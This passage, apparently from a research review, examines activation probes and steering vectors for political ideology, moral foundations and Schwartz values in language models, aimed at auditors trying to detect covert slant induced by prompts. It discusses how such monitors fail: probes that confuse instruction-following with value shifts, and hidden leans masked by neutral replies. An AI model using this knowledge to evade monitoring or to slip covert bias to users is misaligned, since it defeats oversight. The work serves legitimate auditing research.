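Kim and colleagues then used the probes' weights as steering vectors at the most predictive heads. They scaled each vector by the standard deviation of its head's activations and varied the steering strength α from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative). The models wrote 1,134 short statements on nine issues, and GPT-4o rated the slant of each from 1 to 7. On a sample of 21 statements, its ratings agreed closely with the average rating from ten human annotators, who included Democrats, Republicans and independents.

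With at least 64 heads steered, the correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.607 for Llama-2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion. When α went beyond ±30, fewer than 40% of the texts were coherent. Since steering shifted the slant of the texts, the directions have some causal influence on political writing, and names alone can't explain the essay readings.

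In the same experiment, steering heads in Llama-2's first 21 layers had a correlation of 0.540 with the slant of the text, while steering heads in the last 11 layers had no effect (−0.022). Yet one of the model's ten most predictive heads, with a rank correlation of 0.840, is in layer 26, which is among those last 11. An auditor who picks heads by predictive accuracy alone may therefore monitor some that have no effect on the text.

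One steered example is close to covert slant. Kim and colleagues gave Llama-2 a neutral summary of the ADVANCE Act, a US law on nuclear energy passed after the model's training data ended. The model supported the law whether they steered it left or right. It praised the law for helping communities harmed by pollution and climate change when steered left, and for reducing reliance on Russia and China when steered right. A classifier that records only support or opposition would give both answers the same label. A reader who saw both answers would notice the difference in emphasis, but a reader who saw only one might not notice the slant.

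### What carries over to other tasks

If the direction represents a stance, shifting a model's activations along it should affect more than the slant of its essays. Zhang tested this in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B, using probes made the same way.

In the first task, bias detection, the steered models classified 240 policy statements as liberal, conservative or neutral. GPT-4o-mini had written the statements in the names of 40 lawmakers. Llama-2 labeled most of the statements conservative when steered left and liberal when steered right. Zhang compares this to a person who sees bias mainly in the other side. The correlation between steering strength and average label was between −0.72 and −0.99 in Llama-2, where a negative value indicates this contrast effect. Qwen showed the effect in four of five settings. Llama-3.1 did the opposite in four of five, calling more statements liberal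 when steered left.

Each correlation is calculated from seven averages, so it shows how regular the effect is, not how large. The reversal in Llama-3.1 matters more, because it suggests that in one model the direction sets the point from which the model judges a text, while in another it pushes the label itself towards liberal or conservative. Nourji's figures show that the probe is equally accurate on lawmakers in both models, so this accuracy isn't enough to determine what a direction does.

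Zhang also asked Llama-2 to rewrite the 240 statements to be politically neutral. GPT-5 judged that the rewrites leaned further left when Llama-2 was steered left, and further right when it was steered right. For one sentence on transgender rights, the rewrite added a reference to "systemic oppression". If a prompt shifted a model in the same way, the model would be a poor choice to check its own answers for bias, because the shift would affect the checking too.

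Simulated votes were much harder to steer. Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or as a conservative and asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The liberal persona chose Biden at almost every steering strength. With the conservative persona, Llama-3.1's votes shifted in the expected direction, Qwen's hardly changed, and Llama-2 chose Biden more often when steered to the right.

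Zhang concludes that voting may depend on a partly separate representation, or that safety training makes models resist steering on elections. A simpler possibility is that how a liberal would vote in 2020 is obvious, so a model can answer correctly whatever its own leaning. If so, the liberal persona's stability is weak evidence about whether steering changed the model's stance. This explanation can't account for Llama-2's movement in the wrong direction, though, and that movement counts against treating the vector as a general control for political behaviour. A master's thesis by Zhang (2026), also titled *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, extends the question to forms of data besides text.

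### One axis or four

All these probes use a single left–right scale. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that such a scale mixes concepts that don't always align. Their example is France's National Front, which people usually call far-right although some of its economic policies are left-wing.

The problem is worse for probes trained on US lawmakers, because their positions on different issues are correlated. Members who vote for higher taxes on the rich mostly vote for abortion rights too, so a regression on their scores doesn't show which of the two a direction represents. If a prompt moves a model 0.6 to the left on economics and 0.6 to the right on social questions, a probe that weights the two equally will measure no shift, even though the model's answers have changed on both.

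Hu and colleagues therefore divide the axis into four dimensions, each with a left and a right pole:

| Dimension | Left pole | Right pole |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

They took 970 headlines from the news site AllSides and had GPT-4o respond to each from the left and from the right, using keywords for the relevant poles. This gave about 10,000 statements. Because each headline appears on both sides, topic alone can't predict the label, but wording still might. In one pair about tracing unauthorised immigrants, the left-wing text uses the phrase "human rights and dignity" and the right-wing text uses "national sovereignty".

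The researchers trained separate directions for each dimension in eight open models of one to eight billion parameters. At the best layer, logistic-regression probes classified held-out statements with an average accuracy of 92% to 96%, depending on the model. Difference in means reached 64% to 92%. The civil dimension was the hardest to classify in every model, with probe accuracy of 85% to 92%.

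A single left–right probe also did well on these held-out statements, so the results don't show that four dimensions are better. A more informative test used statements based on two outside sources, the 8values political quiz and AllSides' "Rate Your Bias" test. On these, in Llama-3-8B, the single-axis probe lost accuracy while the four specialised probes stayed accurate, which supports using several axes. Hu and colleagues ran this comparison in two ways, but only the first clearly supports separate axes. In the first, each specialised probe classified statements from its own dimension. In the second, each classified the whole outside set, and an economic probe that correctly classifies statements about religion must be detecting something the dimensions share.

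Hu and colleagues also compared the directions with one another. One of their methods finds the main axis of variation between paired left and right statements. With this method, the directions for economic equality (left) and state authority (right) had a correlation of 0.85 in layer 8 of Llama-3-8B and −0.17 in layer 28. They interpret this as an early confusion between left and right that deeper layers resolve. Part of the confusion may come from the training texts, since the keyword lists for both poles include "regulation". Whatever the cause, a score meant to show support for economic equality at layer 8 would also rise with support for state authority.

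Adding more dimensions does not solve the problem from the essays. Hu and colleagues followed each finished statement with the words "The leaning is", which improved detection on the economic statements from outside the training data. This cue in effect prompts the model to name the statement's leaning, so the probe picks up the answer the model is forming. That measures how well a model recognises slant in a text someone else wrote. An output classifier can also detect this slant from the words, and the study doesn't compare the probes with one.

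### A hidden slant, but not from a prompt

None of these experiments tested a prompt that shifts the model while the text stays neutral. The political content was always visible in the text, as a politician's or outlet's name, a slanted statement, or output changed by a steering vector. The correlation of 0.85 on lawmakers and the 96% accuracy on statements are therefore not detection rates for covert prompts. How often harmless prompts would cause false alarms is also unknown.

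The closest example comes from Hu and colleagues, who steered Mistral-7B to the right and asked it whether taxing the rich to provide for the poor has a positive or negative social impact. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-prediction step to the activations of earlier layers, to see the candidate next words at each layer. The top candidate became "negative" in the upper layers, but "subject" replaced it in the last two. "Subject" can begin a reply such as "This is a subjective question, and I can't provide an answer". Similarly, they found that steering Llama-3-8B against a statement's leaning strengthened the word "neutral".

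A classifier that saw only such a reply would label the model as declining to take sides, even though the logit lens showed a clear political lean in earlier layers. However, the researchers created this lean by adding a right-wing vector in layers 15 to 25, and the logit lens may have partly picked up the vector itself. A prompt would have to produce the lean through the model's own computation, and it is not yet known whether that would leave as clear a trace.

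## Moral foundations probes and the effect of a moral history in the prompt

Telling a model that it endorses care or authority moved its Political Compass score by several points, so a probe for moral values might catch a shift that a left–right probe misses. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five moral foundations, with purity renamed sanctity, in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and the other seven were the same models after training to follow instructions.

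### Vectors built from short scenarios

Psychologists have written sets of one-sentence scenarios in which someone violates one moral foundation. In a scenario for the care foundation, a girl laughs at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. Yu and colleagues used a language model to expand such a set to about 200 scenarios per foundation and had human experts review the new ones. They then recorded each model's activation at the last token of every scenario and took differences in means.

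The comparison set consists of scenarios of the same form in which somebody breaks a social convention instead of a moral rule. Subtracting these removes much of what all the scenarios share, such as the format, the onlooker and the misbehavior. It also helps control for tone. Loyalty scenarios scored as more positive than the social-norm ones and authority scenarios as more negative, so the five vectors can't all be measuring negativity.

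Yu and colleagues then tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the base models, posts about authority were the easiest to distinguish from non-moral posts, with a median AUC of 0.61 (0.5 is chance), and posts about loyalty were the hardest, with 0.56. These figures use the best layer for each model and foundation, so they somewhat overstate how well the vectors work. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a third of the layers ranked the posts in the wrong order on average, compared with 4% after instruction training.

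To examine the vectors in more detail, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from tens of thousands. Features often respond to something a person can name. Among those closest to the care vector, some respond to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. But one authority feature responds to job titles such as "assistant professor", and one fairness feature responds to discussions of the strength of a study's evidence. These features track subject matter and vocabulary, which can appear in a text that takes no moral position.

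### What steering along the vectors changed

In the steering test, the models rated the items of a moral foundations questionnaire from 1 to 5 while Yu and colleagues added a foundation vector at the last token. The added vector was at most a fifth as long as a typical activation. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation changed almost in proportion to the steering strength. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a slope of 1.42, so the strongest setting raised its score by about 0.3 points.

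The count of 68 is weaker evidence than it looks. For each combination, the researchers picked the layer with the steepest upward response among those where the response was nearly linear. Small changes to an activation usually have nearly linear effects in any direction, and about half of all random directions would raise a given score. With dozens of layers to choose from, many random vectors would probably pass the same test, but the researchers didn't try any on the questionnaire. They also report only the score of the foundation being steered, so it's unclear whether the care vector raises only the care score or every rating.

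Steering with the ten features closest to each vector gave a steeper response than steering with the vector in 17 of 20 combinations, again at the best layer for each. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering with the features lowered the score on a general knowledge test by about 3.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the vector.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a vector measured against social norms encodes whether a moral foundation is present, not which side a text takes. They write that steering along the care vector "modulates how Care-coded a model's responses are". To test for political effects, they therefore built a direction from authority to care by subtracting the average activation for authority scenarios from the average for care scenarios. Steering a model towards care should make it describe its own views as more liberal. It did so in four of the 14 models, had no effect in four,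 and made the other six describe themselves as more conservative.

The same direction did better on a questionnaire about Schwartz's values, where 76% of 84 changes had the predicted sign. Some of the 84 are averages of others, so there are fewer than 84 independent tests. The paper's main text also presents political ideology as a success, but the results from four of the 14 models do not support this.

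### One probe per foundation

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, instead trained linear probes on three base models from the research institute Ai2, with one to seven billion parameters. The study adds liberty as a sixth foundation. For each foundation, it uses 40 sentence pairs, each with a moral and a neutral sentence matched for length, grammar and topic. The two smaller models have 96 probes each, one for each foundation at each of 16 layers.

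Probes for every foundation reached 100% accuracy on held-out sentences in at least one layer. However, each test set had only 16 sentences, and Reblitz-Richardson points out that a perfect score on 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

The angles between the probes are more informative. In the smallest model, the six directions had an average cosine of 0.26 at layer 7, so they were distinct but shared a component. To test whether any six concepts would show this, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes in the same way for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013. When these non-moral concepts shared a single pool of neutral sentences instead of having matched partners, the average rose to 0.53, about twice that of the moral probes. A careless choice of neutral text can therefore create a common direction among unrelated concepts.

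Moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones, and the study has no set of sentences that are emotional but not moral. The shared component may therefore be partly emotional charge, in which case a prompt that makes a conversation more heated could raise all six readings at once.

### How far the foundations separate

Reblitz-Richardson reports near-perfect accuracy, while Yu and colleagues report an AUC of around 0.6. Most of this gap probably comes from the test data. Reblitz-Richardson's test sentences were as tidy as the training sentences and came from the same language model. Yu and colleagues derived their vectors from invented scenarios and tested them on posts by real people. An auditor's material will usually be more like those posts.

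The studies agree more on how the foundations relate to each other. Yu and colleagues found loyalty and authority almost indistinguishable in all 14 models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two were 0.07 standard deviations apart, while sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart. Loyalty and authority were also the closest pair at layer 7 in Reblitz-Richardson's smallest model, but only by a small margin.

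In both studies, fairness is also nearer to authority than to care, in 12 of the 14 models in one and at layer 7 in the other. This makes political leaning hard to infer from these probes. Liberals put relatively more weight on fairness and conservatives on authority, so a prompt that pushed the model either way could raise the fairness reading. Neither study found the grouping that moral foundations theory predicts, with care and fairness on one side and loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other. Reblitz-Richardson's significance test had too few possible groupings to detect it, so this is weak evidence that the grouping is absent.

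The two studies differ on sanctity. It was separate from the other foundations in 12 of Yu and colleagues' models, but grouped with care at 10 of 16 layers in Reblitz-Richardson's smallest model.

A further check casts doubt on how general these directions are. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the six directions in the largest model from 30 of the psychologists' original scenarios and compared them with the directions from the paired sentences. For the same foundation, the cosine between the two versions ranged from 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty). By the same method, the directions for different foundations within the paired sentences had an average cosine of about 0.41, so the kind of text mattered more than the foundation. Five scenarios per foundation give noisy directions, which lowers the cosines, and Reblitz-Richardson counts it as support that all six are positive. Still, a care probe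 trained on one kind of text may largely detect that kind of text.

### Moral content and moral stance

A contrast between moral and neutral sentences can show that moral content is present, but not which side the model takes. "A soldier should obey an order he dislikes" and "A soldier should refuse an order he dislikes" are both about authority, and both should score well above a sentence about the soldier's lunch. The probe's training labels don't distinguish between them. The scenario vectors have the same limitation, because the scenarios on both sides of the subtraction describe violations.

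Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes to distinguish 300 moral dilemmas from neutral sentences. In one dilemma, a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. Each dilemma direction overlapped more with its own two foundations (0.118 of its variance) than with unrelated ones (0.044), and the two usually contributed about equally. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model keeps both claims in tension before choosing. But the labels only distinguished dilemmas from neutral text, and a model that always sided with the nurse could produce the same equal contributions because the sentence contains both considerations.

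Researchers can look for a direction that tracks stance by changing which examples they contrast. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) does this in 14 models, using pairs made up of an acceptable and an unacceptable version of the same item. Its acceptability direction is the average difference in activations between the two versions, and its topic direction is the average difference between moral topics and topics governed by other norms. Adding the acceptability direction shifted the models' judgements for every kind of pair. Adding the topic direction raised the probability that a model would call something a moral matter by 6 to 39 percentage points, but when questions asked for a judgement, it did not affect moral pairs differently from the others.

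So a model can represent whether something is a moral matter separately from whether it is acceptable. Even the acceptability direction may not reflect a stance on contested questions, because representing an act as widely considered wrong doesn't require taking a side.

Content probes could still detect a change of emphasis, such as when a model reaches the same conclusion by appealing to loyalty with the prompt and to care without it. But a prompt that merely mentions loyalty could also raise the loyalty probe's reading before the model has written anything.

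### A record of past deeds

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, studied how a past deed described in the prompt shifts a model's moral choices. The model is told that it is Alex, that Alex did a certain thing last week, and that a utility company has now credited Alex €30 by mistake. Alex can return all, half or none of it. The deed is unrelated to the credit, and the prompt doesn't instruct the model to act consistently with it.

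La Cava and Tagarelli took 120 good, 120 neutral and 120 bad deeds from a collection of everyday acts with human ratings. They combined these with 120 decisions about money, credit, workload and helping others. They measured the probability of each option label rather than sampling answers, and averaged over three ways of assigning the labels so that a preference for the letter A would cancel out. The table shows how the record changed the probability of the most moral option on held-out cases. It also shows how well a direction in the activations separated good records from neutral ones, and where in the prompt they read it.

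| Model | Good record vs neutral | Bad record vs neutral | AUC, good vs neutral | Where they read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.2 points | −2.2 points | 0.830 | End of record |
| Gemma 2 9B | +9.7 | −5.6 | 0.936 | End of record |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.3 | −1.9 | 0.684 | Before answer |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1 | −1.0 | 0.739 | Before answer |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.585 | Before answer |
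| OLMo 2 7B | +0.9 | −1.5 | 0.681 | Before answer |
| Ministral 8B | +1.8 | +0.9 | 0.731 | Before answer |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.8 | −0.5 | 0.636 | Before answer |

A good record had a statistically significant effect in five models, all except the two OLMo models and Qwen. No model showed a significant change in probability after a bad record.

Most of these shifts would be very hard to detect from the answers alone. If a model returned all the money 70% of the time without the good record and 74% with it, an auditor would need about 2,000 answers in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A reliable reading of the model's internal activations would take much less work.

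### Where the direction comes from

La Cava and Tagarelli computed a difference in means between good and neutral records at both the last token of the record and the last token of the whole prompt, just before the answer. Doing this at every layer except the last gives 62 candidate directions in a 32-layer model.

They chose among the candidates by steering the model with each one on a separate set of cases. They kept a candidate only if adding it made the moral option more likely and subtracting it made that option less likely, at two strengths and in at least two thirds of the cases. The model also had to keep nearly all the probability it had placed on the three option labels before steering, and the candidate had to outperform a direction built from pleasant but morally irrelevant histories. They scored the remaining candidates on the weaker of their two steering effects, on orderly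 movement across the three options, and on how far they outperformed the pleasant direction. They then chose the candidate whose lowest score was highest.

This procedure finds a layer that works well for steering, but in seven of the eight models, another layer better separated good from neutral records. For Gemma 2 2B, the best layer had an AUC of 0.914, compared with 0.830 for the layer the procedure selected.

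The meaning of an AUC also depends on where the activations are read. These models process text from left to right, so an activation at the end of the record cannot depend on the decision that follows. The two highest AUCs both come from that position, so they show that the model represents the deed as good. A classifier given the record could also label the deed as good.

Activations taken just before the answer may also reflect how the record is affecting the choice, and their AUCs ranged from 0.585 to 0.739. OLMo 2 7B had an AUC of 0.681, although the good record moved its choices by only 0.9 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. An auditor who relied on that reading would raise an alarm about a prompt that barely changes the model's choices. It would be better to test whether the cases with the largest rise in the reading also have the largest change in choice, but La Cava and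 Tagarelli do not report this.

### A pleasant record with no moral content

A record of a good deed also describes something pleasant, so La Cava and Tagarelli tested whether the moral content mattered by replacing the good deeds with favourable events of no moral relevance. The good deeds had a larger estimated effect in all eight models, but the difference was significant only in Ministral and OLMo 2 1B, and OLMo 2 1B barely responds to any record.

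The pleasant event by itself had a significant effect in three models. In Gemma 2 9B, which reacted most strongly, a good deed raised the log-odds of the moral option (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the other two combined) by 1.04, and a pleasant event raised them by 0.41. Some of the apparent response to moral history may therefore be a response to cheerful text.

Crediting the good deed to a different person gave a similar result. The effect shrank significantly in four models, but in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral it remained significant and more than half as large as the original. This suggests that the model is partly playing Alex consistently and partly responding to any mention of good behaviour.

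The steering results look more specific to morality. With the same neutral record in every prompt, adding the moral direction raised the probability of the moral option by up to 17.1 points, and subtracting it lowered that probability by up to 16.4. The moral direction had a larger effect than the pleasant one in 14 of 16 comparisons. But these comparisons favour the moral direction, because the researchers had chosen the layer and position partly for its lead over the pleasant one. The difference in effect was also small in some models. In Llama 3.2 3B, adding the pleasant direction raised the log-odds about two thirds as much as adding the moral one.

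The direction applies to more than one kind of decision. When La Cava and Tagarelli calculated it without a domain such as honesty and then steered decisions in that domain, the effect held both ways in seven models, with results pooled over the domains. On a separate set of moral stories, the effect held in five models, while OLMo 2 1B's decisions shifted the wrong way.

In seven models, positive steering also moved choices more than a good record did. The experimenter sets the steering strength, so this is weak evidence about what the record does. The experiments show that adding the direction is enough to change a choice, but not that a good record changes choices through that direction. One could test this by removing the direction while the model reads a good record and checking whether its choices return to the neutral level, but La Cava and Tagarelli steered only prompts with neutral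 records.

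## Value directions with and without a value instruction

La Cava and Tagarelli changed a model's choices by including the record of a good deed in its prompts, without instructing it to value anything. Researchers often build value probes from prompts that do name the value. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues extracted two vectors for each of Schwartz's ten values. They took the *intrinsic* vector from answers the model gave with no system prompt, and the *prompted* vector from answers it gave after an instruction such as "You value Stimulation".

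### Two vectors for each value

The data were 26,334 opening questions from real users' conversations with chatbots, all related to Schwartz's values. The main models were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the prompted condition, each question came with a system prompt picked at random from 500 versions, made by combining five templates with 100 wordings of the value's definition.

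GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer supported or opposed the value, and Han and colleagues used the ratings to sort the answers into those that expressed the value and those that did not. For example, an answer that recommended certifications and promotions as ways to raise one's salary expressed achievement, while an answer on how to stop measuring one's worth by productivity did not. On a sample of 300 answers, the ratings agreed with those of human annotators 91.5% of the time.

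In each condition, the value vector is the difference in means between these two groups. In the prompted condition, the prompts for both groups contain the instruction, so its presence cancels out. The groups differ in whether the model followed the instruction, so "expressed the value" and "followed the instruction" are the same label in this condition.

The intrinsic condition avoids this, but its vector can capture the question's topic as well as the value. Without an instruction, whether an answer expresses achievement depends heavily on the question, as the salary example shows. The intrinsic vector for power makes words such as "industry", "market" and "business" more likely, while the prompted vector does the same for words such as "authority", "dominance" and "prestige", which are closer to what Schwartz means by power.

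### Separating the shared part from the rest

Han and colleagues split each pair of vectors in two ways. The first removes from one vector everything that lies along the other:

v_int without v_prompt = v_int − (v_int·v_prompt / v_prompt·v_prompt) v_prompt

Take v_int = (3, 4) and v_prompt = (5, 0). Their dot product is 15, and v_prompt·v_prompt is 25, so the part left of the intrinsic vector is

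(3, 4) − (15/25)(5, 0) = (0, 4)

Swapping the roles gives the part left of the prompted vector:

(5, 0) − (15/25)(3, 4) = (3.2, −2.4)

Each leftover is perpendicular to the other original vector, and steering with it shows whether one vector can do anything that the other cannot.

The second split looks for one axis that both vectors have in common. With two vectors of equal length, as here, the shared axis runs exactly halfway between them:

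(3, 4) = (4, 2) + (−1, 2)

(5, 0) = (4, 2) + (1, −2)

The shared part is (4, 2). The two remainders are exact opposites, so the method's "intrinsic-unique" and "prompted-unique" axes point in opposite directions along the same line.

### Evidence that the shared part carries the value

If the vectors represent values, adding them should change how a model describes itself. Han and colleagues added each vector at every token while the model answered Schwartz's questionnaire. The model answered either on a six-point scale or in free text, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10. The table gives the average change for Qwen2.5-7B across the ten values and five languages. All the vectors came from English answers.

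| Vector added | Six-point scale | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, with the prompted part removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, with the intrinsic part removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The gains on the six-point scale are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the layer and strength using the same questionnaire. But the vectors also worked on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that scores power-seeking and ethical violations. The prompted power vector raised power-seeking by 11.3% and the intrinsic one by 6.6%, while both benevolence vectors lowered it by about 3%.

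With the intrinsic part removed, the prompted vector keeps most of its effect on the six-point scale but only half of its effect in free text. One possible reason is that the remaining part makes the model agree more readily. This would raise the score for any value, because each item describes a person and the model rates how similar it is to that person. Checking whether the remaining part of the power vector also raises the benevolence score would test this explanation.

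To test the shared axis, Han and colleagues used neurons, the individual units of an MLP. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. They called a neuron shared if its direction, projected onto the plane of the two value vectors, lay within 30 degrees of the shared axis, and defined the two unique groups in the same way. They then multiplied each group's activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the target value's score by 1.44 points for shared neurons, 0.86 for prompted-unique ones and 0.39 for intrinsic-unique ones. The order was the same in Llama, with smaller gaps. In the smallest model, all three groups raised scores slightly in English and lowered them in the other four languages.

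Shared neurons can cause a model to express a value, at least in the two larger models. They also outnumber the unique neurons, which could explain part of their larger effect if the groups weren't matched for size.

It is less clear what individual neurons respond to. An automated method, which describes each neuron using the texts that activate it most, found a recognisable value meaning in only 5% to 9% of the selected neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, conformity and power have the same three leading shared neurons, one of which responds to words such as "daily" and "monthly".

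Another check is whether the axes are arranged like Schwartz's circle, as they should be if they carry the meaning of the values. Han and colleagues rotated and scaled the axes to fit the theoretical circle as closely as possible and measured the fit with R² (1 is perfect). For the four broad groups of values, R² was between 0.60 and 0.71 in the three models, but even random directions scored 0.53 to 0.56 because four points are easy to fit.

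For the ten separate values, the shared axes in Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.29, and random directions scored 0.23. In the other two models, the shared axes beat random directions by less than 0.01. In all three models, the shared axes scored higher than the same axes with shuffled labels. The axes of difference between intrinsic and prompted vectors showed no circle, which supports the idea that value meaning is mainly in the shared part. But the models recover only the broad layout of the circle, and not strongly.

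### What an instruction adds

For each of the ten values, Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one. The differences point in a similar direction, with an average pairwise cosine of 0.476. Random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would average close to zero. The differences would have little in common if each instruction strengthened only the value it named.

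The mean of the ten differences accounts for 48% to 68% of their variance. This largely restates the first figure, because ten vectors of equal length with that average cosine must have at least

(1 + 9 × 0.476) / 10 ≈ 53%

of their squared length along the mean direction. Roughly half of what an instruction adds is therefore the same whichever value it names, and the rest depends on the value.

Han and colleagues interpret the common half as compliance with instructions. Steering along it also made models more likely to follow instructions unrelated to values. This fits how they built the vectors, since the two groups of prompted answers differ in whether they obey the instruction.

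Evidence from tasks that don't involve values is mixed, however. In one test, the models had to translate a sentence so that it referred to a person as a woman or as a man. The strongest steering raised the share of translations with the correct gender from 46% to 52% for Llama and from 40% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B. In a second test, the models had to follow simple constraints, such as including a keyword or producing valid JSON, a data format. The same steering cut accuracy from 30% to 15% for Llama and from 21% to 10% for the smallest Qwen model. Only Qwen2.5-7B improved, by two percentage points.

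Han and colleagues conclude that the direction makes a model use its existing abilities but doesn't give it new ones. That doesn't explain why Llama lost half its initial accuracy. Strong steering may have damaged the output, or "compliance" may describe only part of the component.

Another part may be a tendency to repeat the prompt's words. With the intrinsic part removed, the prompted vectors strongly promote the value's name and its synonyms, in Chinese and Russian as well as English. Steering Qwen2.5-7B with them produced repetitive answers in which only 20% of word pairs were distinct, compared with 40% for the intrinsic vectors with the prompted part removed. An output classifier could catch this repetition without access to activations.

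A careful writer of a covert prompt would avoid naming the value. Han and colleagues tested something similar by rewriting their prompts as descriptions of behaviour. The achievement prompt, for example, described seeking out difficult tasks and never mentioned success. The resulting vectors still promoted a narrow vocabulary. They scored 0.159 on a scale where higher means more varied, compared with 0.141 for vectors from the original prompts and 0.313 for the intrinsic vectors. Keywords leaking from the prompt therefore do not fully explain the narrowing.

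### Two ways for a detector to fail

The small vectors from the projection example show what this means for a detector. Suppose an auditor uses the prompted vector (5, 0) as a probe. Three changes in the activation then give these scores:

| What happened | Change in activation | Score with prompted probe (5, 0) | Score with shared probe (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value shift under an instruction | (5, 0) | 25 | 20 |
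| Value shift without an instruction | (3, 4) | 15 | 20 |
| Strong instruction, no value shift | (4, −8) | 20 | 0 |

The prompted probe scores the harmless instruction higher than the real shift that occurred without an instruction, so no threshold can catch both shifts without also flagging the harmless instruction. A detector trained on prompted examples may therefore flag any strong instruction, such as a demand to answer only in rhyme, and miss a shift with another cause.

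The shared probe does better in this example, but I chose the numbers to make the geometry easy to see. In a real model, the shared axis may still contain information about topic, because both vectors compare answers to different questions. The probe might also miss a shift caused by a record of past actions, which is neither an instruction nor the model's default behaviour.

A probe can have this problem and still be highly accurate on the condition it was trained on. Logistic-regression probes distinguished answers that expressed a value from those that did not with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.95. It would be more useful to train the probe on prompted answers, test it on intrinsic ones, and then apply it to strong instructions with no moral or political content. The harmless prompts used as a baseline for measuring a shift should also include some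 of these instructions.

The same concern applies to persona vectors, which represent character traits. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) describes a common way to build them. The model answers under a prompt that induces the trait ("Respond like a strategic planner") and under one that suppresses it, and the vector is the difference between the mean activations in the two cases. If the model obeys both prompts equally, the subtraction should cancel out general compliance. But, as with lie probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions, the answers are labeled only by what the model was told to do.

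Han and colleagues found a sign of such contamination when they compared their vectors with published persona vectors for altruism and forgiveness. The intrinsic power vector had a cosine similarity of 0.03 with the altruism vector, and the prompted power vector had 0.23. For forgiveness, the similarity rose from −0.21 to 0.09. An instruction to value power should not make a model more altruistic or forgiving, so these increases probably reflect something that prompted vectors share regardless of the trait.

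Other probes have to be tested to see how seriously the problem affects them, and Gilg and colleagues have evidence that their preference probe detects more than compliance.

### Using the compliance component as a detector

Han and colleagues suggest using the component to detect attempts to exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions. For stance shifts, a high reading would indicate that an instruction is driving the answer, even if the answer looks neutral. A secret-activist prompt, for example, might produce a high reading because it is a demanding instruction.

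The reading would be of limited use on its own. Companies give their assistants long system prompts about tone, format and forbidden subjects, which the assistants are supposed to follow. The component is by definition similar for every value, so it can't show which instruction the model is following or whether that instruction is political.

The compliance component could be more informative alongside the shared axis. If both rise, the model is probably expressing a value because the prompt told it to. A rise on the shared axis alone would suggest a shift without an instruction, and a rise in compliance alone would suggest an ordinary request. This is still a proposal, because the experiments used the component to steer the model, not to classify prompts.

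### Whether vectors preserve the structure of values

A vector can also change answers without representing the value. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with seven ways of building steering vectors and a finer version of Schwartz's theory that divides the circle into 20 values. Its data set contains about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that supports a value and one that is neutral towards it. Because both answers address the same question, topic influences these vectors less than it influences the intrinsic vectors, and there is no instruction to obey.

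Four of the methods work from activations, including the difference in means and a version of it computed on sparse-autoencoder features. The other three search for any vector that makes the model choose the value-supporting answer. In theory, values k steps apart on the circle should have a cosine similarity of cos(k × 18°), which is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. Abootorabi and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare these predictions with the measured similarities between the vectors for all 190 pairs of values.

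| Method | Match with circle, base model | Match with circle, instruction-trained | Accuracy gain, Qwen | Accuracy gain, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 | +10.0 points | +19.9 points |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 | +11.7 | +17.6 |
| Rotation towards the difference in means | 0.40 | 0.20 | +9.4 | +17.6 |
| Path along a classifier's gradient | 0.27 | 0.21 | +9.7 | +6.6 |
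| Preference optimisation | 0.12 | −0.01 | +8.9 | +6.3 |
| Direct optimisation of the answer | 0.11 | 0.06 | +9.6 | +6.0 |
| Shift from one training step | 0.03 | −0.06 | +5.5 | +7.5 |

The first two columns are for Qwen3.5-9B, and the gains are for the base versions of that model and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen, most of the output-optimised vectors steer nearly as well as the others, but they show no significant match with the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues argue that these vectors exploit shortcuts, because the optimisation can produce any direction that flips the answer, whether or not the model uses that direction to represent the value. On Llama, three of the four activation-based methods also steered far better, so the claim that the two families steer equally well holds only for Qwen.

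For an auditor, this favours directions built from activation differences. It also shows that successful steering does not establish what a direction means. The weaker match after instruction training is a concern because the assistants people use have had that training.

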